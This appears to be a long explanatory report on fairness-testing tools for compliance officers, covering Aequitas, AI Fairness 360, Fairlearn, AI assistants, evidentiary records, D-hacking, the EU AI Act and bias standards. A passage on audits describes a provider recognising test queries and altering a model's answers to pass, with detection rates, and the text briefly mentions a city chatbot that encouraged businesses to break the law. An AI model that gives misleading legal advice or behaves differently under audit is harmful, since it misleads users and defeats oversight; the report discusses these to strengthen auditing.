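None of these features would affect an employer that never opened the software. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool. If employers also had to register any claim to be exempt, the city would have a list of claims to check, and an employer using a tool without being on the register would be breaking the law.

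## How well do existing tools serve people who are not data scientists?

Most fairness tools are libraries for the programming language Python, which makes it hard for a compliance officer who doesn't program to check a system herself. Aequitas is an exception, because it has a web page where anyone can upload a table of decisions. But getting a report from Aequitas is much easier than working out which of the results matter legally.

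### What can a compliance officer do without help?

Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, describe a tool that they built at the University of Chicago for policymakers as well as data scientists. An online guide, also titled *Aequitas*, lists four steps in the web version:

1. Upload the data.
2. Choose the protected groups, and a reference group to compare the others with.
3. Choose the metrics and how large a disparity to tolerate.
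4. Read the report.

The officer in the worked example could do all of this herself. If she made group A the reference group and set the tolerance at 80%, the web version's six metrics would give these results:

| Metric | What it compares | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A | Within 0.8 to 1.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parity | Group's share of everyone recommended | 67% | 33% | 0.50 | No |
| Proportional parity | Selection rate | 50% | 37.5% | 0.75 | No |
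| False positive rate parity | Share of unqualified applicants recommended | 20% | 12% | 0.60 | No |
| False discovery rate parity | Share of recommended applicants who are unqualified | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | Yes |
| False negative rate parity | Share of qualified applicants rejected | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | Yes |
| False omission rate parity | Share of rejected applicants who are qualified | 20% | 12% | 0.60 | No |

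Four of the six figures are outside the range, but they mean quite different things. The equal parity figure is low partly because group B has fewer applicants. The false omission gap disadvantages group A, whose rejected applicants are more likely to have deserved a recommendation. An American disparate-impact claim would start with the 0.75, but the officer couldn't learn that from the table.

Before the release, early users, both data scientists and policymakers, also complained that they could not connect so many metrics to their own problem. Saleiro and colleagues therefore worked with policymakers to design a "fairness tree", in which the user answers questions such as whether a decision will help people or hurt them. If it will help, the harm comes from wrongly leaving people out, so the user should look at the false negative and false omission rates. Neither rate is the impact ratio,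 and in the worked example one passes and the other fails.

Even the developers' own results need careful reading. A large American city wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to reoffend, out of about 400,000. Of the African Americans whom the model did not select, 5.6% reoffended, compared with 3.5% of white people. Saleiro and colleagues listed the ratio of these rates, 1.6, among the model's disparities. But their figures imply that the model selected only about 50 of some 90,000 African Americans. Even if all 50 reoffended, leaving them out of the calculation would have lowered the 5.6% by only about 0.05 percentage points. The 5.6% therefore almost entirely reflects the group's recorded reoffending rate, and would have been much the same if the city had chosen people at random.

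IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn require more skill. A user installs AI Fairness 360 by typing a command, and some of its algorithms need extra packages. *Microsoft Fairlearn*, an entry in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools, still lists an interactive dashboard, but the library that Weerts and colleagues describe draws its charts through Python code. The OECD does not vet the tools in its catalogue, and the entry gives no examples of Fairlearn in use. An officer can decide what either tool should measure and can check the results, but someone else usually has to run it.

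AI Verify, developed by Singapore's government, combines technical tests, including fairness tests, with a checklist on how an organisation manages its system. Veritas, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore developed with financial firms, takes a similar approach to uses such as credit scoring. An engineer still has to supply the model and data, but a compliance officer can answer many of the process questions. Neither tool can determine whether a disparity is lawful. Some commercial products, such as the automated New York audit, need no programming, but a product built around one rule performs only the analysis that rule requires.

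#### Does anyone still maintain them?

*Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) found that developers were actively maintaining only 20 of 62 open-source fairness projects. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) found no earlier study of how people use and maintain these tools.

Version 0.6.1 of AI Fairness 360 dates from 8 April 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360*, and PyPI, the main index of Python packages, still listed that version in May 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)*, a June 2026 record of the project, shows 210 unresolved problems and requests and no change to the code for over a year.

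Version 1.0.0 of Aequitas was released on 30 January 2024, and Safety CLI's *Aequitas* still listed it as the latest version a year later. According to the project's GitHub page, this version adds methods for correcting a biased model. Its examples are notebooks, which mix text with Python code, so the new features mainly serve data scientists.

An old tool can still give correct results, because the formula for a selection rate does not go out of date. But it may stop working with newer software, and reported errors may go unfixed. An organisation that depends on an old tool should check its results against a few cases worked out by hand.

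### Should a tool use legal terms?

Aequitas and AI Fairness 360 both borrow from discrimination law. Saleiro and colleagues' Aequitas paper uses the "80% rule" as an example of a tolerance and reports some results as "disparate impact". The OECD catalogue entry for AI Fairness 360 mentions a component called DisparateImpactRemover.

There is a reasonable case for this, because a newcomer needs somewhere to start, and she can tell from a familiar term which of six figures a lawyer will ask about. She can also change the tolerance if her lawyer prefers another.

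The labels are often wrong. In the reoffending study, Saleiro and colleagues reported a twofold "disparate impact" for African Americans, because the model selected 0.055% of them and 0.028% of white people. But the people selected got help, so a lawyer would see African Americans as the favoured group on that measure.

The name DisparateImpactRemover is dangerous because it suggests that the tool removes legal liability. The tool edits people's data differently depending on their group, so that the groups look more alike to the model. This may narrow a gap in outcomes, but it cannot remove a disparate impact claim, which also depends on whether the practice is justified. In American hiring, the edit could itself break the ban on altering test results by race or sex.

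Weerts and colleagues kept legal terms out of Fairlearn's documentation to avoid misusing them. This prevents mistakes like the ones above and makes sense for a tool with users in many countries. But users may borrow a threshold from another toolkit, and the documentation can leave out a legal risk. For example, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer finds a separate cut-off for each group, a practice the same American ban covers.

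Statistical terms are not much safer, because their definitions also vary between tools. In Fairlearn, demographic parity means equal selection rates. Saleiro and colleagues use it to mean that each group makes up an equal share of the people selected. In the worked example, the first definition gives a ratio of 0.75 and the second gives 0.50, so an officer comparing two reports might think the system had changed.

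*seeBias* marks the range from 0.8 to 1.25 on its charts but warns users not to treat it as a definitive sign of disparity. Its summary table omits demographic parity because that measure can be controversial, for example when disease risk really differs by sex. An American employer would therefore not find an impact ratio in the table.

Legal terms help if the tool ties each one to a country, a date and a type of claim. "Impact ratio below the four-fifths line, US employment, June 2026" is accurate and useful to a lawyer. "Disparate impact: fail" is wrong whatever the data, because the software has not assessed whether the practice is justified.

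### What have studies of users found?

Most research on the users of these tools has studied people who build models. In 2021, Lee and Singh compared six open-source toolkits and questioned practitioners about them. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a literature survey, reports their finding that the toolkits have a steep learning curve and their complaint about the lack of guidance on choosing one.

Deng and colleagues then asked practitioners to think aloud while working with toolkits. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) reports that these practitioners knew the limits of their expertise and wanted help from specialists in the relevant field. Earlier studies had also found that people often changed their task to fit the tool. Changing the task can ruin a legal analysis. If an employer ranks applicants but the tool accepts only yes-or-no decisions, someone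 has to invent a cut-off, and the impact ratio is then calculated from decisions the employer never made.

Balayn and colleagues recruited 30 practitioners between April and June 2022. Eleven had experience with Fairlearn and nine with AI Fairness 360. Participants who were new to the toolkits did a modelling task, took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and then did a second task, so the researchers could compare what they did before and after the tutorial.

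The toolkits made participants more aware of fairness metrics and more likely to use them, but did not make them think more about harms the metrics miss, such as those from building a system that should not exist. The toolkits could encourage a "checkbox culture", in which people ran the metrics without considering their limits. How people used a toolkit depended heavily on their training and on what their employers rewarded.

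All 30 participants developed, deployed or evaluated models, so the study does not show whether a compliance officer could use either toolkit. The checkbox finding is still a warning for compliance departments, which have a stronger reason than data scientists to want a completed form. Some lenders, for example, searched for alternative models mainly to satisfy an examiner.

These studies are now several years old, and later work has widened the question from fairness toolkits to AI governance in general. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, sorted 226 tools by the people they address and the stage of a system's life they cover. Only 82 of the tools (36.3%) came with any evidence that someone had checked their usability or effectiveness, and a hypothetical case study was enough to count. (The paper gives the number without such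 evidence as 151, but the remainder is 144.)

Of the 82 validated tools, 78.0% were aimed at developers and 18.3% at organisational leaders. Only 26.8% covered monitoring after launch, although a deployer's compliance officer may not see the system until then.

The review by Kuehnert and colleagues has no separate category for compliance officers. It groups compliance experts with product managers as "designers" and counts auditors as "deployers". It excludes tools meant for governments, so it provides no evidence about regulators. Some tools intended for a role may also be too hard for people in that role to use. The review lists AI Fairness 360 as an example for designers, but few compliance experts could run it unaided.

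Only two validated tools covered every stage: an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and a fairness checklist from Microsoft. Both consist of questions, so an officer can use them without programming, although she may need an engineer to answer some of them.

### Do newer tools need less skill?

The biggest change since the early studies is that general-purpose AI models can write the code. An officer who has never programmed can give one a table of decisions and ask for Fairlearn's metrics by sex and ethnicity. The need for Python is now a much less serious obstacle, but she still has to choose the comparator and the controls, and check where the data goes. If she relies on Article 4a of the EU AI Act to process ethnicity data, sending it to an outside AI service could break the condition that no other party gains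 access.

Some researchers have tried to make the results easier to read. Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025) describe their toolkit, *humancompatible.detect*, as accessible to non-experts, although it still requires a few lines of Python. It searches combinations of traits for the subgroup with the largest disparity and names that subgroup in a short rule. In their invented example, a classifier accepts the same proportion of every race and of every age group but rejects all young Blue people. The toolkit reports "Race = Blue AND Age = 0-18" with a value of 0.111.

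The rule is easy to understand, but the number printed beside it is easy to misread. The number is the gap between the subgroup's share of accepted people and its share of rejected people. An officer might read 11% as a modest difference in selection rates, when in fact no one in the subgroup was accepted. The subgroup's selection rate would be a better figure to print.

#### Asking an assistant

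*Bita* (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) describes an assistant of the same name that software testers use through conversation instead of programming. A tester describes a system to Bita, which finds relevant passages in a collection of fairness research and sends them with the tester's question to OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Bita can suggest possible sources of bias, look for gaps in a test plan and propose things to explore, but none of these functions calculates an impact ratio from an organisation's records.

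Johnson and colleagues tried Bita on two products, a sign-language translator and a "smart lipstick". It flagged that the translator's test plan included no older signers and that the lipstick's plan did not cover different lighting conditions. These are sensible suggestions, but neither product makes decisions about jobs, credit or benefits. The researchers also used a fixed set of prompts, and they acknowledge that professional testers have yet to assess Bita.

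The paper also compares Bita with existing tools and concludes that only Bita has a conversational interface. The comparison is not always reliable, since it marks AI Fairness 360 as having no bias detection, although detecting bias is one of that toolkit's main purposes.

In one sample conversation, Bita has been discussing a loan approval system when the user asks it to review a test plan, and it replies with advice about an appointment scheduling system. The paper does not explain whether the user had uploaded a plan for a different system. Either way, the advice to test by age, gender and language would suit almost any product, so a hurried reader might not notice the switch.

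#### When a fluent answer is legally wrong

Legal questions are riskier still, and Johnson and colleagues did not test any. Kuehnert and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that encouraged businesses to break the law. Looking up sources before answering makes an assistant less likely to invent things, but Bita's collection contains fairness research and tool documentation, not statutes or judgments. An assistant could accurately quote a computer science paper that defines disparate impact as a ratio of 0.8 or less and still misstate the law. It could also recommend separate cut-offs to an American employer because they are standard in the fairness literature.

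An answer can also be out of date. If a credit card lender asked in September 2026 whether Regulation B covers disparate impact, an assistant relying on documents from the spring would say yes, which was correct until 21 July. A discrimination lawyer would probably catch these mistakes, but people use an assistant because they have no lawyer to ask.

An AI model in a fairness tool can still turn an officer's description of a dispute into settings for her to confirm, and explain the results. Tested code should do the calculation, and every statement about the law should come from the dated rule library, with a link to the text. If the library has no answer, the model should report this and refer the question to a lawyer.

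### What should a compliance officer see?

The tool should start with plain questions instead of a menu of metrics. "Who says the system treated them unfairly?" and "Who else was competing for the same thing?" help identify the protected trait and the comparator. The fairness tree's question about help or harm is also worth keeping. If the software had used the answer to label the results, it could have shown that a high selection rate was an advantage in the reoffending programme.

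Different users need different views of the same analysis. A compliance officer needs the finding, the choices behind it and any questions she must settle before launch. An engineer needs the code and the inputs that contribute most to the gap between groups, while a regulator needs figures that are comparable across companies. All three views should draw on one stored result, so that a vendor cannot show its customers one number and a regulator another.

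Each result should express uncertainty in words and in figures. *seeBias* already shows 95% confidence intervals for many of its measures. A confidence interval is a range of values reasonably consistent with the data. For the worked example, a tool could print:

> The system recommended people from group B three-quarters as often as people from group A. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.87, so it may or may not be below 0.8.

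If the system had instead selected 10 of 20 people from one group and 7 of 20 from the other, the range would run from 0.33 to 1.47. The tool should then state that the data cannot show which group the system favours.

*seeBias* also converts precision into the number of people a system must flag to find one true case, which is 1.25 in both groups of the worked example. "Four out of five recommended applicants were qualified" is even easier to understand because it uses whole numbers.

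At a few points, the compliance officer needs legal advice more than another chart. The tool should pause there and draft a question for her to send to a lawyer.

| What the user does | Question for the lawyer |
|---|---|
| Tries to change scores, data or cut-offs according to a person's group | Would this be disparate treatment or direct discrimination? |
| Adds a control that removes most of the gap | Would a court accept this control, or does it come from the treatment in dispute? |
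| Finds a clear gap with no recorded justification | May we keep using the system while we investigate, and how should we document the investigation? |
| Rejects a fairer model that performs almost as well | Could a claimant use this decision against us? |
| Asks whether the system is lawful | Is the disparity justified under the law that applied on the date of the decision? |

These pauses should be rare. If the tool referred every small gap to a lawyer, users would learn to click through the warnings without consulting one. When the tool pauses, the officer should be able to continue only by entering either the lawyer's name and answer, or her own name and her reason for going ahead without legal advice.

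## What must a fairness report contain to serve as evidence?

A judge or regulator usually took no part in the analysis behind a fairness report, and may read the report years after the decisions it covers. Suppose the employer in the worked example submits one page stating that its hiring system has an impact ratio of 0.75. The figure is correct, but the reader cannot tell which version of the system it describes, which applicants the analyst left out, or whether the analyst tried six other calculations first.

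### What does the reader need to check?

The report has to identify the system precisely. A version number such as "4.2" may not be enough, because two models built by the same procedure can treat people differently. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) cites research in which models that differed only in their random starting point or the order of their training data showed noticeably different gaps between groups. The report should therefore give the cut-off, the settings and a hash of the model file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file.

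The report must also state where the data came from, the period it covers, and how many people were excluded from each group and why. Exclusions that look routine can change the result. If the employer dropped 40 rejected applicants in group B because their forms were incomplete, the impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.83.

The report also needs to state how the analyst defined the groups, which tests they ran or rejected, how uncertain the results are, and who made each choice. A second analyst should be able to rerun the whole analysis from stored data, code and software versions. These records help in a US federal court, where the party presenting an expert's analysis must show that the analysis more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods.

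### How can accurate figures mislead?

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways a company can make an unfair system look fair. The company can calculate many metrics and report only the favourable ones, as a vendor would by reporting the worked example's equal true positive rates and omitting the 0.75. It can also keep one metric but add or remove traits, for example by reporting results for sex and race but not for Black women.

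A company can also choose a favourable sample. If a system's true impact ratio is 0.75, about one in five samples of the size used in the worked example will show 0.8 or more by chance. A company that drew ten samples of that size would have roughly a 90% chance of finding at least one such result to publish.

Black, Gillis and Hall call this kind of selection "D-hacking", short for discrimination-hacking. It can happen by accident, when a developer searches for the fairest model and picks one that looked fair on the test data only by chance. Black, Gillis and Hall trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using Fairlearn to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women. They repeated this ten times, splitting the data into training and test sets differently each time.

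| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on one selected division |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression had by far the largest average gap but looked the fairest on the selected division. A report containing only the last column would lead readers to choose the worst model, even though every number in that column is genuine.

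The gap also depends on where a developer tests the model. When the researchers trained and tested models in the county that includes Boston, the random forest had the smallest gap, at 1.0 point. In a more rural area nearby, its gap was 5.9 points and the support vector machine's was 2.7. A vendor's report should therefore state where the test data came from.

Black and colleagues point out that American courts have long made claimants show that a disparity does not result from chance or a convenient comparison. They argue that a company claiming its model is fair should have to meet a similar standard. That seems right, especially when only the company controls the data.

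### What if the system behaves differently during an audit?

An auditor who submits test applications relies on the provider to answer them with the real system. A dishonest provider could recognise the audit and change some of the answers. According to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), a few changes may be enough to mislead the auditor, particularly when one group in the test is small.

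Suppose an auditor submits 200 applications from each group, and the real system would recommend 100 from group A and 75 from group B. The provider could raise the ratio of group B's recommendation rate to group A's from 0.75 to 0.8 by changing five of group B's rejections to recommendations, or to 1 by changing 25.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues that an auditor can detect such changes only if they already know something about the likely answers. For example, 20 of the 400 applications, chosen at random, could come from real people whose results the auditor already has. The auditor would then have a 73% chance of catching at least one altered answer if the provider altered 25, but only a 23% chance if it altered five.

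Another defence is to stop the provider from fitting its changes to the test set. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* proposes an "oblivious" protocol with this aim. A cruder method is to mix test applications with ordinary ones over several weeks, because a provider can plan its answers more easily if it receives the whole test at once. However, fictitious applications in a live process waste recruiters' time and could push real applicants down a ranking.

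An audit can also test the wrong version of a system by honest mistake. The vendor's test interface may run a newer version than the one the employer uses, which is another reason to record the hash.

### Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Software can make some of these tricks harder by keeping a log that reveals alteration. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone deletes an unfavourable test, the later hashes no longer match. The company also has to give the latest hash to an outsider, or it could rebuild the whole log undetected.

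| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan lodged before the analysis | Choosing the metric, comparator or sample after seeing the results | Analysts may already know the historical data. Useful later analyses need a separate label. |
| Log that reveals alteration | Quietly deleting or backdating a test | Little money, but it misses analyses that someone runs outside the tool. |
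| Results over many divisions of the data, with confidence intervals | Presenting a lucky result as typical | More computing time. It does not help if all the data comes from the wrong population. |
| Sample drawn by the auditor | Picking only favourable records | The auditor needs the full list of applicants and an independent count to check it against. |
| Hidden test data held by a regulator | Tuning a model to pass a known test | The regulator must build realistic data and replace it regularly, because developers can gradually learn to pass even a hidden test. |
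| Direct access for the regulator | Relying on answers or extracts that the company prepared | Expert staff, security and protection for trade secrets. |

A small employer does not need all of these for a routine check. A lodged plan and a log cost little and would expose much of the selective reporting described above. Regulators could reserve hidden data and direct access for large vendors, whose errors affect many employers.

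### How far do the EU AI Act's records help?

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into use, and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts", test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Smaller companies may supply the contents on a simplified form.

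The word "all" is useful against D-hacking because a provider that ran eleven tests and filed only the best one would not have complied. The provider might argue that the other ten were informal experiments, but a tool can weaken that argument by logging every run automatically.

| Part of the fairness report | Where the AI Act covers it | What a discrimination case may still need |
|---|---|---|
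| System version and later changes | Annex IV, points 1 and 6 | The employer's own cut-off and settings |
| Data source, selection and cleaning | Annex IV, point 2(d) | Records of the employer's real applicants |
| Tests and metrics | Annex IV, points 2(g) and 4 | The impact ratio, if the provider chose other metrics |
| Reasons for design choices and trade-offs | Annex IV, point 2(b) | The employer's reasons for using the system |
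| Record of events during use | Article 12 | Each applicant's inputs, score and result |
| Performance after launch | Article 72 and Annex IV, point 9 | Selection rates at each employer |

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how they operate. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A hiring system's log could therefore record when the system ran without storing enough data to recalculate a selection rate. A draft standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026.

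A provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but providers and deployers can usually delete their logs after six months. A claimant who sues two years after a rejection might find that the provider's test reports still exist but the record of the decision about her has been deleted. An employer should base its log retention period on the time limit for bringing claims.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its system after launch under a written plan. Deployers may supply the information, but the article does not list selection rates as part of it, so a provider and its customers should agree by contract who will calculate them. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the plan, three months before the main duties for hiring systems begin.

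Discrimination can also trigger a duty to preserve evidence. If a system leads to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, the Act counts this as a "serious incident". The provider must report and investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A fairness tool should therefore be able to save a fixed copy of the model, data and log.

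### Do technical standards set a pass mark?

The three main documents on bias leave the threshold to the organisation, as far as their published requirements and descriptions show.

The draft European standard prEN 18283 matters most for the AI Act. If the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard and cites it in its Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. It was still a draft in November 2026, the date of the English edition listed by the German standards body DIN in *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). DIN describes measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, and mentions no numerical limit.

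The description covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification". The test in equality law is different, because an employer can get exactly the system it specified and still discriminate. The presumption would also be limited to the AI Act, so it would not decide a claim under the equality directives.

Critics may have little time to change the first edition of the European AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that these standards can skip the formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. The committee would then address comments in the next version.

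The international specification ISO/IEC TS 12791 is already available. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), requires an organisation to set its tolerances before evaluating a system and justify them in writing. The organisation must also write a test plan, explain its choice of metrics and state when it will test again. These are good rules for evidence, but the tolerances concern how correct the outputs are, so an employer could meet them without calculating an impact ratio. *Standardised bias?*, an academic commentary, stresses that the document is a technical specification, not a full standard.

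IEEE 7003-2024, a standard published in January 2025 by an international engineers' association, describes processes such as choosing validation data and stating where a system should not be used (IEEE, 2025). Its central document is a "bias profile", which DLA Piper's *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025) describes as a record of decisions about bias throughout a system's life. The profile is therefore a suitable place to record the judgements in a fairness report.

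Without a pass mark, "complies with ISO/IEC TS 12791" tells a court how an organisation tested, but not whether the result was acceptable.

### Should testing protect a company?

In American litigation, a claimant can usually demand the other side's relevant documents, so an employer that finds a ratio of 0.75 and does nothing has created evidence against itself. An employer that never tests avoids creating this evidence, but its applicants are no better off.

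Some companies have their lawyers commission the test, hoping that legal privilege will keep it confidential. DLA Piper advertises "privileged bias testing", which shows there is a market for it but not how common it is. Privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, not the underlying facts, so a claimant can still ask for the decision records and have her own expert calculate the ratio.

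Secrecy can also weaken a company's defence. The company generally cannot cite a favourable test while withholding closely related ones, and in California evidence of testing can help a defendant. In the EU, a refusal to disclose may help establish a presumption of discrimination.

A safe harbour would go further, by reducing or removing liability for companies that test properly and fix what they find. American credit law already has a narrow version. A lender can keep the results of a "self-test" out of a lawsuit if it corrects any likely violation and the test produces information that is not in the lender's loan files. Sending paired applications through a model might qualify, but the most common use of a fairness tool, calculating an impact ratio from past decisions, would not.

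The case for a broader safe harbour is that companies can find problems that applicants cannot see. A company that fears the results will test less, or share them only with its lawyers, and any disparity will last longer. In New York, auditors described clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Protection in return for disclosure might have led some of them to publish.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that an applicant who lost a job to an unlawful system would bear the loss because the company was immune. A safe harbour could also reward companies more for testing than for the results. If the company chose the metric and the sample, D-hacking would give it legal protection as well as a flattering report.

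An alternative is to require companies to search for less discriminatory models, as Black and colleagues propose. Failing to test would then be a legal risk in itself, which would give companies a reason to look for problems, and applicants would keep their claims.

A limited safe harbour could work alongside such a duty. It might reduce a regulator's fines, but not compensation for applicants or a court's power to stop the practice. To qualify, the company would have to file its plan in advance, let an auditor draw the sample, give the regulator every result and correct problems by a deadline. A safe harbour from fines would do little for American hiring at present, because employers mainly face private suits over disparate impact, so a duty to test would probably achieve more there.

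### A one-page model report

This invented report covers the 1,000 applications in the worked example. A record identifies what the analyst examined, the software calculates a finding, and a named person makes each judgement. A real report would give people's names as well as their roles.

| Type | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Question | Does the automated filter disadvantage group B? US employment, disparate impact, law as of 30 June 2026 |
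| Record | System | Version 4.2, vendor's default settings, model hash ending 7c1e |
| Record | Data | Employer's decision log for one job, 1 January to 30 June 2026; 1,040 applications |
| Record | Exclusions | 40 duplicates: 24 in group A and 16 in group B |
| Record | Groups | Applicants' own answers, collected before the decision; none missing |
| Record | Test plan | Lodged with the outside auditor on 15 June, before anyone calculated results by group |
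| Computed | Selection rates | Group A: 300 of 600 (50%). Group B: 150 of 400 (37.5%) |
| Computed | Impact ratio | 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.87 |
| Computed | Role of chance | *z* = 3.9; chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 10,000 samples |
| Computed | Size of the gap | At group A's rate, the system would have recommended 50 more people from group B |
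| Computed, not in plan | True positive rates | 80% in both groups, using recruiters' view of who was qualified. Vendor requested this on 8 July |
| Computed | Rerun | A second analyst reproduced every figure on 10 July from the stored data and code |
| Judgement | Comparator | All applicants, because the definition of "qualified" is in dispute. Compliance officer, 15 June |
| Judgement | Comparison rejected | Local workforce, because the complaint concerns the filter and not recruitment. Compliance officer, 15 June |
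| Judgement | Is the filter job-related? | Undecided. The employer has no validation study. Employment lawyer to advise by 31 July |
| Judgement | Is there a fairer alternative? | Undecided. Vendor to search under a plan that the compliance officer approves |
| Judgement | Use in the meantime | Recruiters will review every rejection, whatever the applicant's group. Head of hiring, 13 July |
| Judgement | Is the disparity unlawful? | No conclusion until the lawyer has advised |

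The vendor could still quote the equal true positive rates in its brochure, but anyone with the full page would see who asked for them and when. The software should print the undecided lines even when nobody has filled them in, because without them a reader could easily mistake the 0.75 for a verdict.
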